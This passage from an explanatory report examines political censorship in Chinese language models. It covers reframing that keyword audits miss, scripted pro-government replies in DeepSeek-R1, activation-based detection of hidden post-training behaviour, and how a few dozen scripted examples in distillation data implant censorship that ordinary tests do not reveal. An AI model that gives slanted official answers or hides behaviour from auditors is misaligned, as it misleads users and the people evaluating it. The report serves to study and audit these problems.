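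Better image recognition may partly explain the change. A model that doesn't recognise a photograph of the 1989 protests will describe some people in a square and has nothing to reframe, while a newer model that recognises the event has to say something about it. Recognition also mattered in Yang and colleagues' other tests, where models reframed 36.5% of the time when the subject was named in text, compared with 9.8% when they were shown a picture of the same subject. The Qwen models also became larger, the fourth has a different architecture, and the typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for a favourable phrase. With only four generations to compare, Yang and colleagues describe the change but don't claim a statistically established trend (p = 0.083).

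The overall comparison between Chinese and Western models is also uncertain. The Chinese models reframed 12.9% of the time and the Western ones 4.0%, a ratio of 3.2. GPT-5.5 and the human raters also found more reframing by the Chinese models, but their ratio was closer to 1.6. With only two Western models, the difference was not statistically significant at the level of whole models. The effect of language was clearer, as every model reframed more often in Chinese (16.0% of the time on average) than in English (5.9%).

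These rates are probably too low. In a sample of 200 answers, the two judging models missed more than half of those that at least two of the three human raters called reframing, and they rarely flagged any others.

### How much Chinese models differ from one another

Tests of text models in 2026 show wide differences between Chinese companies. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting particular claims. Most of the benchmark concerns propaganda, but one part used 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, and, for comparison, 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The researchers counted how often a model wrote a post that kept the claim intact. Posts that softened the claim did not count, so the measure picks up some reframing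 as well as refusals.

| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | −14 |

Quelle and colleagues report that for ten of the 19 models, readiness to write posts dropped by less than 10 points when the posts criticized China. Nine of these ten are Western, so the figure mainly reflects how readily most Western models write such criticism. The tenth, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows that a Chinese company can release a model that writes these posts almost as readily as any others, at least in English and through an API.

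GLM 5.2 is also relevant to Pan and Xu's third check, because its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), made ChatGLM, the model from before the Measures with the low refusal rate. If Z.ai's models still restrict political content less than others do three years later, ChatGLM's low rate may be due as much to its developer as to its date. The comparison is loose, because writing a post on request differs from answering a question.

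Part of the drop for Kimi K3 came from its provider's filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China before the model could reply. For the other models, Quelle and colleagues could not separate the effects of filtering from those of training.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, asked in Traditional Chinese and English, including whether Taiwan is a country and who governs it. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government without evasion or Beijing's official phrases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages. All six Chinese models failed the benchmark, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none of the questions.

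Ko, who did most of the scoring, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. The pass mark also favors one side of the dispute, since an answer that set out both governments' claims without endorsing Taiwan's sovereignty could fail. Even so, the zeros for Qwen3 Max and R1 are hard to dismiss. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", a standard Chinese government phrase, and its service returned an error for several other questions.

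Ko pays most attention to DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers as propaganda for foreigners, but admits that this is speculation. The evidence is thin. Only four questions had different results in the two languages, and an exact test on those four gives a p-value of 0.125, not the 0.046 in the paper. Another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English. The Chinese questions also used the characters standard in Taiwan, so DeepSeek may have adapted its answers to a likely Taiwanese reader.

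Waight and colleagues ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages, but it also declined many questions and wrote only 41% of the critical posts requested in *InfoOps Bench*. A model's refusal rate is therefore a weak indicator of how favourable its answers are.

The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes another audit, by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media, and the models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. That figure combines both kinds of response, so it doesn't measure how common active reframing is.

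### What a refusal rate leaves out

Suppose an auditor asks two models 100 sensitive questions each. Model A refuses 40, reframes 10 and answers 50 accurately. Model B refuses 5, reframes 60 and answers 35 accurately. Model B gives fewer accurate answers even though it refuses one-eighth as often, so refusal rate alone can be a misleading measure of openness.

Automatic checks make this worse. When Yang and colleagues searched their models' answers for typical words of refusal, they caught 73% of the refusals and only 4.6% of the reframed answers. If the same check ran on the two invented models, it would flag these numbers of answers:

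| Invented model | Refused | Reframed | Accurate | Flagged by a keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | about 30 |
| B | 5 | 60 | 35 | about 6 |

When a new version of a model refuses less often, the developer may have loosened the restrictions or taught the model an acceptable answer. Chinese standards limit how often a model may refuse, which gives companies a reason to teach acceptable answers. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that a Qwen model refused 23 of 27 prompts about the events of 1989 and gave the official account when it did answer, so fewer refusals could mean more answers that repeat the official account.

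Users who get a refusal can tell that something is missing and look elsewhere, but a fluent answer in official language gives them no such warning. Pan and Xu expect the greatest harm to people who know little about a subject and ask in order to learn. Users who already know what happened in 1989 may ask about it only to test the model.

Pan and Xu's measure of complete inaccuracy includes some of these answers, but only those that leave out all the key facts. It would not include an answer that said Gao Yu was a journalist whom the authorities arrested for harming the nation. To identify that answer as a problem, an auditor has to judge the framing as well as the facts, and people often disagree about framing. In Yang and colleagues' study, the three human raters agreed far more on whether a model had refused (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement after allowing for chance) than on whether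 it had promoted the government's account (0.39). So many audits rely on refusals partly because they are much easier to count reliably.

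## Whether refusals come from the training text, later training or the service's filters

A chatbot's training text, its post-training and the service's filter can each leave a user without an answer, so counting refusals does not show what caused them. A researcher can investigate the cause by putting the same question to the base model, a downloaded copy of the finished model and the company's own service, because each cause should produce a different pattern of results.

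| Main cause | Base model | Downloaded finished model | Company's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Lacks the fact, or has a tilt | Same gap or tilt | Same gap or tilt |
| Post-training | Can supply the fact | Refuses or reframes | Refuses or reframes |
| Service filter | Can supply the fact | Answers | Blocks or withdraws the answer |

Real results are less clear-cut than the table. Because a base model only continues text, a researcher has to give it the start of a sentence and check whether it completes the sentence with the relevant fact. A weak model may fail this test on any subject, censored or not. Recent web text also contains many chatbot answers, so a new base model may learn some refusals before its post-training begins.

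The causes can also overlap. Suppose a base model can supply the facts for 80 of 100 sensitive questions, the downloaded copy answers 30 and the service answers 25. Missing knowledge then explains about 20 of the failures, post-training 50 and the filter 5. But the filter might have blocked 60 questions if the model had not already refused most of them, so its small share would not mean the company filters lightly. Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and English questions could not separate the causes, and the evidence for each comes mostly from different studies of different models.

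### Facts that Qwen3 sometimes supplies

If a finished model gives a correct and detailed answer even occasionally, its training text probably contained the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to avoid, such as the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. For the main test, they had both models answer 90 of these questions ten times each and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

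The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones. Qwen3, for example, usually contradicted the documented facts about the Uyghurs but occasionally stated them. When asked to judge their own answers, the models picked out the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

This is good evidence that the Qwen3 models have much of the knowledge, but weaker evidence about why they seldom use it. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the developer trained the models to suppress it, but a corpus with both official and independent accounts could also produce mixed answers. The researchers preferred questions with mixed answers to ones that the model always refused, so their results do not show how much Qwen3 knows about censored subjects in general. To find out what post-training contributes, a researcher has to compare a model before and after it.

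### Qwen2.5 before and after post-training

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) reports such a comparison for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It compares activations rather than answers. Activations are the numbers a model computes in its layers while it processes a prompt.

Post-training changes a model's activations on almost every prompt, so simply subtracting one model's from the other's would reveal little. The researchers therefore first trained the base model to imitate the finished model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then gave both models 518 new groups of ten prompts each, on subjects from Harry Potter to explosives. One group covered politically sensitive subjects in China. For each prompt x, they measured the difference that remained:

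score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations in layer l at the last token of the prompt. The adjusted base model has learned how the finished model handles everyday requests, so the score should be low for those. A high score means the finished model processes a prompt in a way that the adjusted base model could not learn from everyday requests.

The group on sensitive Chinese subjects ranked first of the 518, above even requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks, which developers routinely train models to refuse. Its score was between 3.6 and 5.0 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts (the figure varies with the measure, and the paper's main text and appendix disagree slightly). When the researchers repeated the procedure with the base and finished versions of Llama 2, the same group scored below average, so turning a base model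 into a chatbot does not always produce such a high score.

Haselhorst and colleagues generally do not call the effect deliberate, because their method detects every consequence of post-training, intended or not. Alibaba may have written special answers for these subjects, or the people who rated answers may have marked down blunt ones about Chinese politics without being told to. In one appendix passage, the researchers do express "high confidence" that the behaviour was deliberate, but this goes further than the experiment supports and conflicts with the limitations listed in the paper.

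The spike also doesn't show what the base model knows. If the base and finished models shared the same bias or gap in knowledge from the training text, their activations would match and the score would stay low. Post-training would raise the score whether it made Qwen more censored or more candid about China.

The signal was modest compared with those from models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden behaviour. An early DeepSeek model gave a much weaker signal, at 1.8 standard deviations on one measure and 0.9 on the other. Llama 2 is also a limited control, since it was trained on very little Chinese text. A better control would be a model that a company outside China had trained on plenty of Chinese text.

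In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, another study of activations, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found political behaviour in the weights. They searched Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Communist Party's positions, and they found no counterpart in Llama. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how closely Qwen's answers followed the official account. Both models had been through post-training, so the feature could have come from the training text or later training. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, so a model can acquire a national slant without a censorship law.

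### Scripted replies in DeepSeek-R1

The case for post-training is strongest for DeepSeek-R1. Naseh and colleagues looked for questions that R1 in particular would not answer. They started with 1,965 articles from China Digital Times, a media organisation that archives writing censored in China. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with a scripted reply.

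Only 2.7% of these replies were open refusals. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and produced a stock statement favourable to China. For instance, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been Chinese territory "since ancient times".

International affairs involving China were the most common subject among the 10,030 prompts, and Taiwan and the Communist Party also came up often. The Tiananmen protests were the most common historical event and Xi Jinping the most common person. These counts partly reflect what people post about online, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category to make the comparison fairer. R1 refused or gave a scripted reply to all 30 questions in 66 of the 96 categories, and to more than 90% in 86 of them. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at 67%, and 77% for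 the Dalai Lama.

R1 behaved this way outside DeepSeek's service too, so the service's filter was not the cause. R1 learned to write out its reasoning during post-training, so it almost certainly learned to omit that reasoning on certain subjects then too. Web text contains plenty of official statements about Taiwan, but a model would not learn from it to put an empty reasoning section before them.

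A comparison with DeepSeek-V3 supports this. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, but when V3 ran on Microsoft's cloud, it gave scripted replies to only 12.9% of the 10,030 prompts and refused 0.5%. This exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers had chosen prompts on which R1 failed. But R1 also failed on most of the newly written questions, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Since both models had the same pretraining, most of the gap must come from later training.

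R1's behaviour also depended on the language of the prompt. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 refused or gave a scripted reply to 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek's later training may have emphasised some languages more than others. The training text could also explain the pattern, because Chinese state media is probably scarcer in Farsi.

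A host can add its own instructions or filters, which may be why the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not stand out on Chinese subjects. Researchers therefore get the clearest test by running the model themselves.

### Models trained on R1's answers

Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to make six smaller models from R1, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. When Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts, the models refused or gave scripted replies to between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. The rate was low for both the Qwen and Llama versions, so starting from a Chinese company's model was not enough to produce R1's scripted replies. Casademunt and colleagues also found in early tests that the larger Llama version made false statements significantly less often than R1.

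Whether distillation passes on censorship probably depends on which answers the developer includes. Naseh and colleagues added R1's scripted replies about Taiwan to a distillation set of 1,000 samples and used it to train a finished Qwen2.5-7B model. With 30 added examples, the new model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, while scores on three mathematics and science tests stayed about the same.

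A developer could therefore accidentally pass on R1's behaviour by including a few dozen of its scripted replies in the training data, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal it. The experiment may make this look easier than it usually is, because it started from the same finished Qwen2.5 model in which Haselhorst and colleagues found the spike on Chinese subjects. A model without that history might need more examples.

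A low refusal rate does not show that a distilled model has no political slant. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature for alignment with the Communist Party in a later DeepSeek model, distilled from an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B. The feature could have come from R1's answers or from Qwen.

### Answers that the services withheld

Researchers have to test the public services to study their filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five of them in March 2025, with web search switched on. They put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. They recorded both the text on the screen and the data the service sent to the browser, which let them tell refusals written by the model from blocks imposed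 by other software.

The services blocked questions at three stages:

- **Input.** The service stops the question before any search or answer begins.
- **Search.** The service stops after the model has chosen its search terms, or after the results have arrived.
- **Output.** The model starts to answer, and the service then cuts off, hides or replaces the text.

The table counts each question once in each of the three written forms, which makes 240 per service.

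| Service | Questions it blocked at least once | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's chatbot | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

Output blocks are the clearest evidence of a filter, because the model has already produced some or all of an answer. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, its server sent the browser an answer that named Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu's service sent complete answers to the browser but sometimes displayed only a word or two. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withheld were, on average, nearly as long as their normal ones.

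In these cases the model did answer, but the filter hid what it wrote. The hidden answers may not have been candid, though. Xi's leadership of China is public knowledge, and his name alone may have triggered the filter.

Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs. In Chinese, all four blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, which suggests that they used separate lists for each language.

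Output blocks were much less predictable, probably because the model worded its answer differently each time. A service blocked the answer to a question in all five runs in only 29 of 349 cases. An audit that asks each question once will therefore misjudge some questions.

A service with web search switched on can find facts that its model never learned, so a correct answer from it is weak evidence about the model's training text. The 33 websites that appeared most often in the search results included seven that China's firewall blocks, such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

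Ablove and colleagues note that the open versions of the models do not have these filters. They counted only blocks by the service and left out refusals and slanted answers from the model itself, so Doubao's low figure does not mean it discusses Chinese politics freely. The companies have also changed their services since March 2025.

A filter and learned behaviour can affect the same service. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. The service returned an error message about risky content for four topics and a blank reply for eight, which both suggest a filter. For another 72, R1's written reasoning dealt with the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of this happened with 20 less sensitive topics.

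The 72 omissions probably came from the model, although outsiders cannot see whether DeepSeek's software alters an answer after the reasoning. The count is probably too low, because the keyword test would miss a scripted answer that repeats the topic's name.

### How restrictions spread with open weights

A filter applies only on the company's service, but behaviour learned in training is copied with the model's weights and remains unless someone retrains the model to remove it. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight models refused more requests about China than otherwise identical requests about other places. Their experiment could not separate the model's behaviour from the service's, but the result suggests that copies run elsewhere would keep some of the restriction.

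American companies now use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by two US House committees on Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the report, American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Alibaba's service filter does not operate on those servers, but what the models learned in training can still affect their answers.

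The 80,000 interactions measure how much people use the model, not its political influence. Most guests presumably ask about bookings and refunds, and Airbnb's own training may have changed how the model handles politics, though a travel assistant might still have to say which country Taipei is in. Learned refusals and slants should matter more in products that summarise news or help students with history.

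Users of those products may not know where the model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees, warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees were mainly concerned with security and dependence on Chinese suppliers. One of their recommendations, an inventory of a product's AI components, would also help anyone checking for political slant, who could then test the original model.

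## Ways to correct for censored training text

Developers can try to correct for censored text when they assemble the corpus, when they retrain a finished model, or when the model answers a question. Changing the corpus can alter what a model knows, while later corrections mostly alter how it uses that knowledge, unless they add new text.

### Removing state text from the corpus

The simplest filter drops every page hosted on a listed government or news domain. In CulturaX, the list that Waight and colleagues compiled would catch only about 12% of the pages that match state-coordinated media. The list covers 7.64% of the Chinese documents, so a developer would discard about 14.5 million of them, including a great deal of ordinary news, to remove about 380,000 matches. Another 2.7 million matches would remain because most of the copying is on sites that a developer would be unlikely to list.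 Some copies may come from news outlets outside China that quote scripted articles.

A developer can search for the wording instead, as Waight and colleagues did with runs of five words. This finds copies on any site, but only of articles the developer already has, and it usually misses paraphrases and translations. Deleting every matched page would also remove pages that quote an official announcement in order to criticise it. Cutting only the copied passage would keep the criticism but remove the statement it answers.

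In the Llama 2 experiment, the copy trained on general web text without such matches still became more favourable to China, so removing them does not leave a neutral corpus. The experiment can't show how much the filter helped, because no copy was trained on unfiltered web text. A random sample of 41,517 unfiltered pages would have contained only about 680 matches, so the filter probably made little difference. Filtering could matter more on subjects such as party plenums, where matches are far more common.

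Ahmed and colleagues recommend a broader clean-up that would remove all censored text. The classifier they built to recognise such text could in principle filter it out. In their news test, it missed 7% of state articles and wrongly flagged 13% of independent ones. At those error rates, filtering a corpus of 900 state articles and 100 independent ones would leave about 63 state articles and 87 independent ones, raising the independent share from 10% to 58%.

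The filter would probably do more harm on ordinary writing from the mainland. King and colleagues found that many complaints about officials survive censorship, and a classifier trained to recognise a mainland encyclopedia may well flag those too. The developer would then delete criticism that the censors had left online.

Developers have a good reason to filter text before training. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the influence of particular texts from a trained model without making the model worse.

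### Replacing what censors deleted

Filters cannot restore deleted text. In the earlier hypothetical example, a perfect filter would remove all 500 scripted articles, leaving 100 critical documents and 100 approving ones. Approving documents would then make up 50% of the total, compared with 10% before the censorship.

The developer could make up the difference by counting each surviving critical document more than once in training. With *a* approving documents, *k* surviving critical ones and a weight of *w* on each critical one, the simple model from that example learns this probability of approval:

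p = a / (a + wk)

With 100 documents of each kind, a weight of 9 brings p back to 10%. If the developer had not removed the scripted articles first, the weight would have to be 54. In general, once the scripted articles are gone, the right weight is 1/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of critical documents that the censors deleted. Outsiders seldom know d, and weighting cannot work if the censors deleted every critical document.

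Weighting also restores only the proportions. If the deleted documents were eyewitness accounts of a protest and the remaining ones are complaints about traffic, counting the complaints nine times adds no information about the protest. It also makes the model more likely to reproduce the complaints verbatim.

The missing facts have to come from other sources, such as Chinese Wikipedia, newspapers published abroad or translations. Chinese Wikipedia's own pages make up only about 76,000 of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The closest thing to a supply of deleted text is an archive such as the one kept by China Digital Times. Naseh and colleagues collected fewer than 2,000 articles from it, compared with the half a million scripted articles in Waight and colleagues' collection. Still, a few articles might supply the basic facts about an event with no other surviving account in Chinese. Adding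 such text is the most promising remedy for deletion, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from experiments, such as the one with Wikipedia and Grokipedia, in which changing the source changed a model's politics.

### R1 1776, a retrained DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to correct a finished model is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in 2025. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes it as a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, and calls its answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors, and Perplexity trained R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about them.

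Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, with people and language models judging the answers. The original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive prompts, while R1 1776 censored none. R1 1776's general ability hardly changed. Its largest drop on four public benchmarks was in competition mathematics, from 80.96% to 79.8%.

The 85% depends heavily on the prompts and on what counts as censorship. The same test gave DeepSeek-V3 a rate of about 73%, whereas Naseh and colleagues found that V3 refused or gave scripted replies to about 13% of their prompts. Perplexity's judges also looked for evasive and overly sanitised answers, which may explain part of the gap.

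Naseh and colleagues confirmed the main claim when they put their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 and it answered all of them. They had also obtained answers to most of these prompts from the original R1. To compare accuracy, they used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more factual for 600 of the prompts. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5%. In one case R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

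These are comparisons made by other language models, so they don't show how many errors either model made. But they suggest that R1 already had much of the relevant knowledge, and that the retraining improved its willingness to answer more than its accuracy.

The correction also weakened when the model was compressed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, both as released and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. Companies compress models this way to make them cheaper to run. The compressed model refused ten groups of sensitive subjects, including human rights, Taiwan and censorship, while the uncompressed one refused none. Perhaps the retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them undid some of the change.

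Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model, but its own service ran a compressed version until the company fixed the problem in April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no refusals when they tested Perplexity's service, perhaps because they did so after the fix. Rager and colleagues conclude that auditors need to test the version people use.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) showed in *Refusal Steering* that developers can reduce a model's refusals without adding to what it knows. Its answers then rest on what it learned before, so if its training text was slanted, it may give slanted answers more often. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly says that R1's censorship is not "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core".

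Retraining also corrects only one release. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, three months after Perplexity's version came out, and anyone who wanted the newer model without its restrictions would have had to retrain that one too. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, describes a test in which the non-profit SpeechMap.ai asked successive DeepSeek models 50 sensitive questions. In Chinese, the share of complete answers fell from 52% for V3 to 30% for the first R1 and 2%, or one question, for the update.

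### Asking in English

Users can't change a model's training, but they can change the language of the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by writing prompts in English that asked for answers in Chinese. The table shows for how many of the seven models the researchers counted a difference between the two scripts as censorship bias.

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
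| Refusals | 6 | 6 |
| Opinion | 4 | 6 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 | 3 |
| Word associations | 3 | 0 |

English prompts removed the differences in word associations and slightly reduced the number of models whose Simplified Chinese answers looked more censored, but more models showed a difference in opinion. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that English prompts reduced the bias in most models without removing it, so the language of the answer must matter too. The table only modestly supports this, because it counts significant differences and doesn't measure their size.

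The clearer benefit of prompting in English was that the models refused less. Across both scripts, refusals fell from 17,685 in Chinese to 8,741 in English, although Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for almost half the drop. Prompts about dissidents were among those refused far more often in Chinese, so someone looking for information about a political prisoner would have had a better chance asking in English.

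Reading the answer in English as well may help more. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found propaganda in only one of R1's 1,200 English answers, while in Chinese R1 produced about 1.5 times as many such answers as OpenAI's o3-mini-high. But that study included ordinary subjects such as finance and technology, and Naseh and colleagues found thousands of English prompts about sensitive subjects that drew scripted replies from R1. The China Media Project found that both versions of R1 gave the Chinese government's position in English on Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. In a NewsGuard audit, several chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Using English therefore seems to reduce the problem, but least reliably on the subjects that matter most to the Chinese government.

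It also doesn't help people who read only Chinese, unless the company translates for them. Waight and colleagues note that a company could translate every question behind the scenes. That would remove the gap between languages, which they call "just a visible symptom", but state media would still influence the model.

Ahmed and colleagues also advise users to choose smaller models and say that Anthropic's seemed least affected, but their own results hardly support either point. Across the eight tests on sensitive subjects, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each had one fewer positive result than their larger counterparts, but Gemini 1.5 Flash had one more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 3.2 had the fewest positive results, with three, while the two Claude models had four and five.

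### Retrieving from named sources

A service can also search for documents, base its answers on them and cite them. This could fill some gaps, because the model can look up facts it hasn't learned. Citing the documents also addresses one of Waight and colleagues' main worries, that a language model "launders" state rhetoric by separating it from its source. A reader who sees that a claim about local elections comes from Xinhua can discount it, which they can't do when the chatbot presents the claim as its own.

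The argument for retrieval is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces censorship bias. A search engine can have the same imbalance as a training corpus, since state news is usually free and many independent newspapers charge. The model also selects the quotations and writes the summary. Retrieval probably works best when the service shows sources from both inside and outside the censored country and readers check them.

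### What would an unbiased model say?

All these remedies need a standard for what counts as unbiased. Researchers who try to remove gender bias from word embeddings can often agree on one, for example that "doctor" should be no closer to "man" than to "woman". Yang and Roberts doubt that a similar standard exists for democracy, freedom, surveillance or social control, and ask how anyone would test for it. The only standard they can suggest is that nobody has excluded certain ideas from the training text in advance. This explains what is wrong with a censored corpus without requiring people to agree about democracy. But it gives developers little practical help because, as Yang and Roberts admit, it is hard to find out afterwards which views are missing.

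Political balance is the goal that companies advertise most often. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude a score of 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation. But balance depends on which views are weighed against each other. A state that publishes enough can make its own view look like half of the debate, and an answer midway between China's official account of the 1989 crackdown and those of witnesses would be wrong about the killings. Measuring balance against other models has a similar problem, because the choice of models matters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* used this method because it had no agreed standard of truth, and it acknowledges that its mostly Western comparison group affects the result. With Chinese models as the comparison group, the Western ones might have stood out.

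**Factual accuracy** is a better target for questions that have a factual answer, such as whether soldiers fired on protesters. Checking accuracy would also have exposed R1 1776's mistakes about Qin Yongmin, which counting refusals did not reveal. But an answer can be slanted without being false. NewsGuard found that chatbots often gave answers that were not provably false but resembled Chinese propaganda, more often in Mandarin than in English. Facts alone also can't settle whether a surveillance programme justifies the loss of privacy, because that is partly a question of values.

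The Oversight Board proposes human rights as a standard and wants developers to build human rights analysis into training and evaluation. That standard could help developers decide whether a model should write a protest flyer, but it is less useful for deciding how favourably the model should describe a government.

**Disclosure of training data** avoids the need to choose a political target. If companies published what they trained on, outsiders could search it for state text, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX, and users could judge the result for themselves. Ahmed and colleagues say that more openness would also let them make stronger causal claims. The developers of the open model Tulu 3 published the post-training data that taught it what to refuse, so Rager and colleagues could check their audit method against a known list of 36 subjects.

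Companies have strong reasons not to publish their training data, since it gives them an advantage over competitors and revealing it can expose them to lawsuits. Disclosure alone also does not correct a model, and few users would study a list of billions of pages. Even a complete list would include only the pages the company collected, so researchers would still need outside records to learn what censors had deleted.
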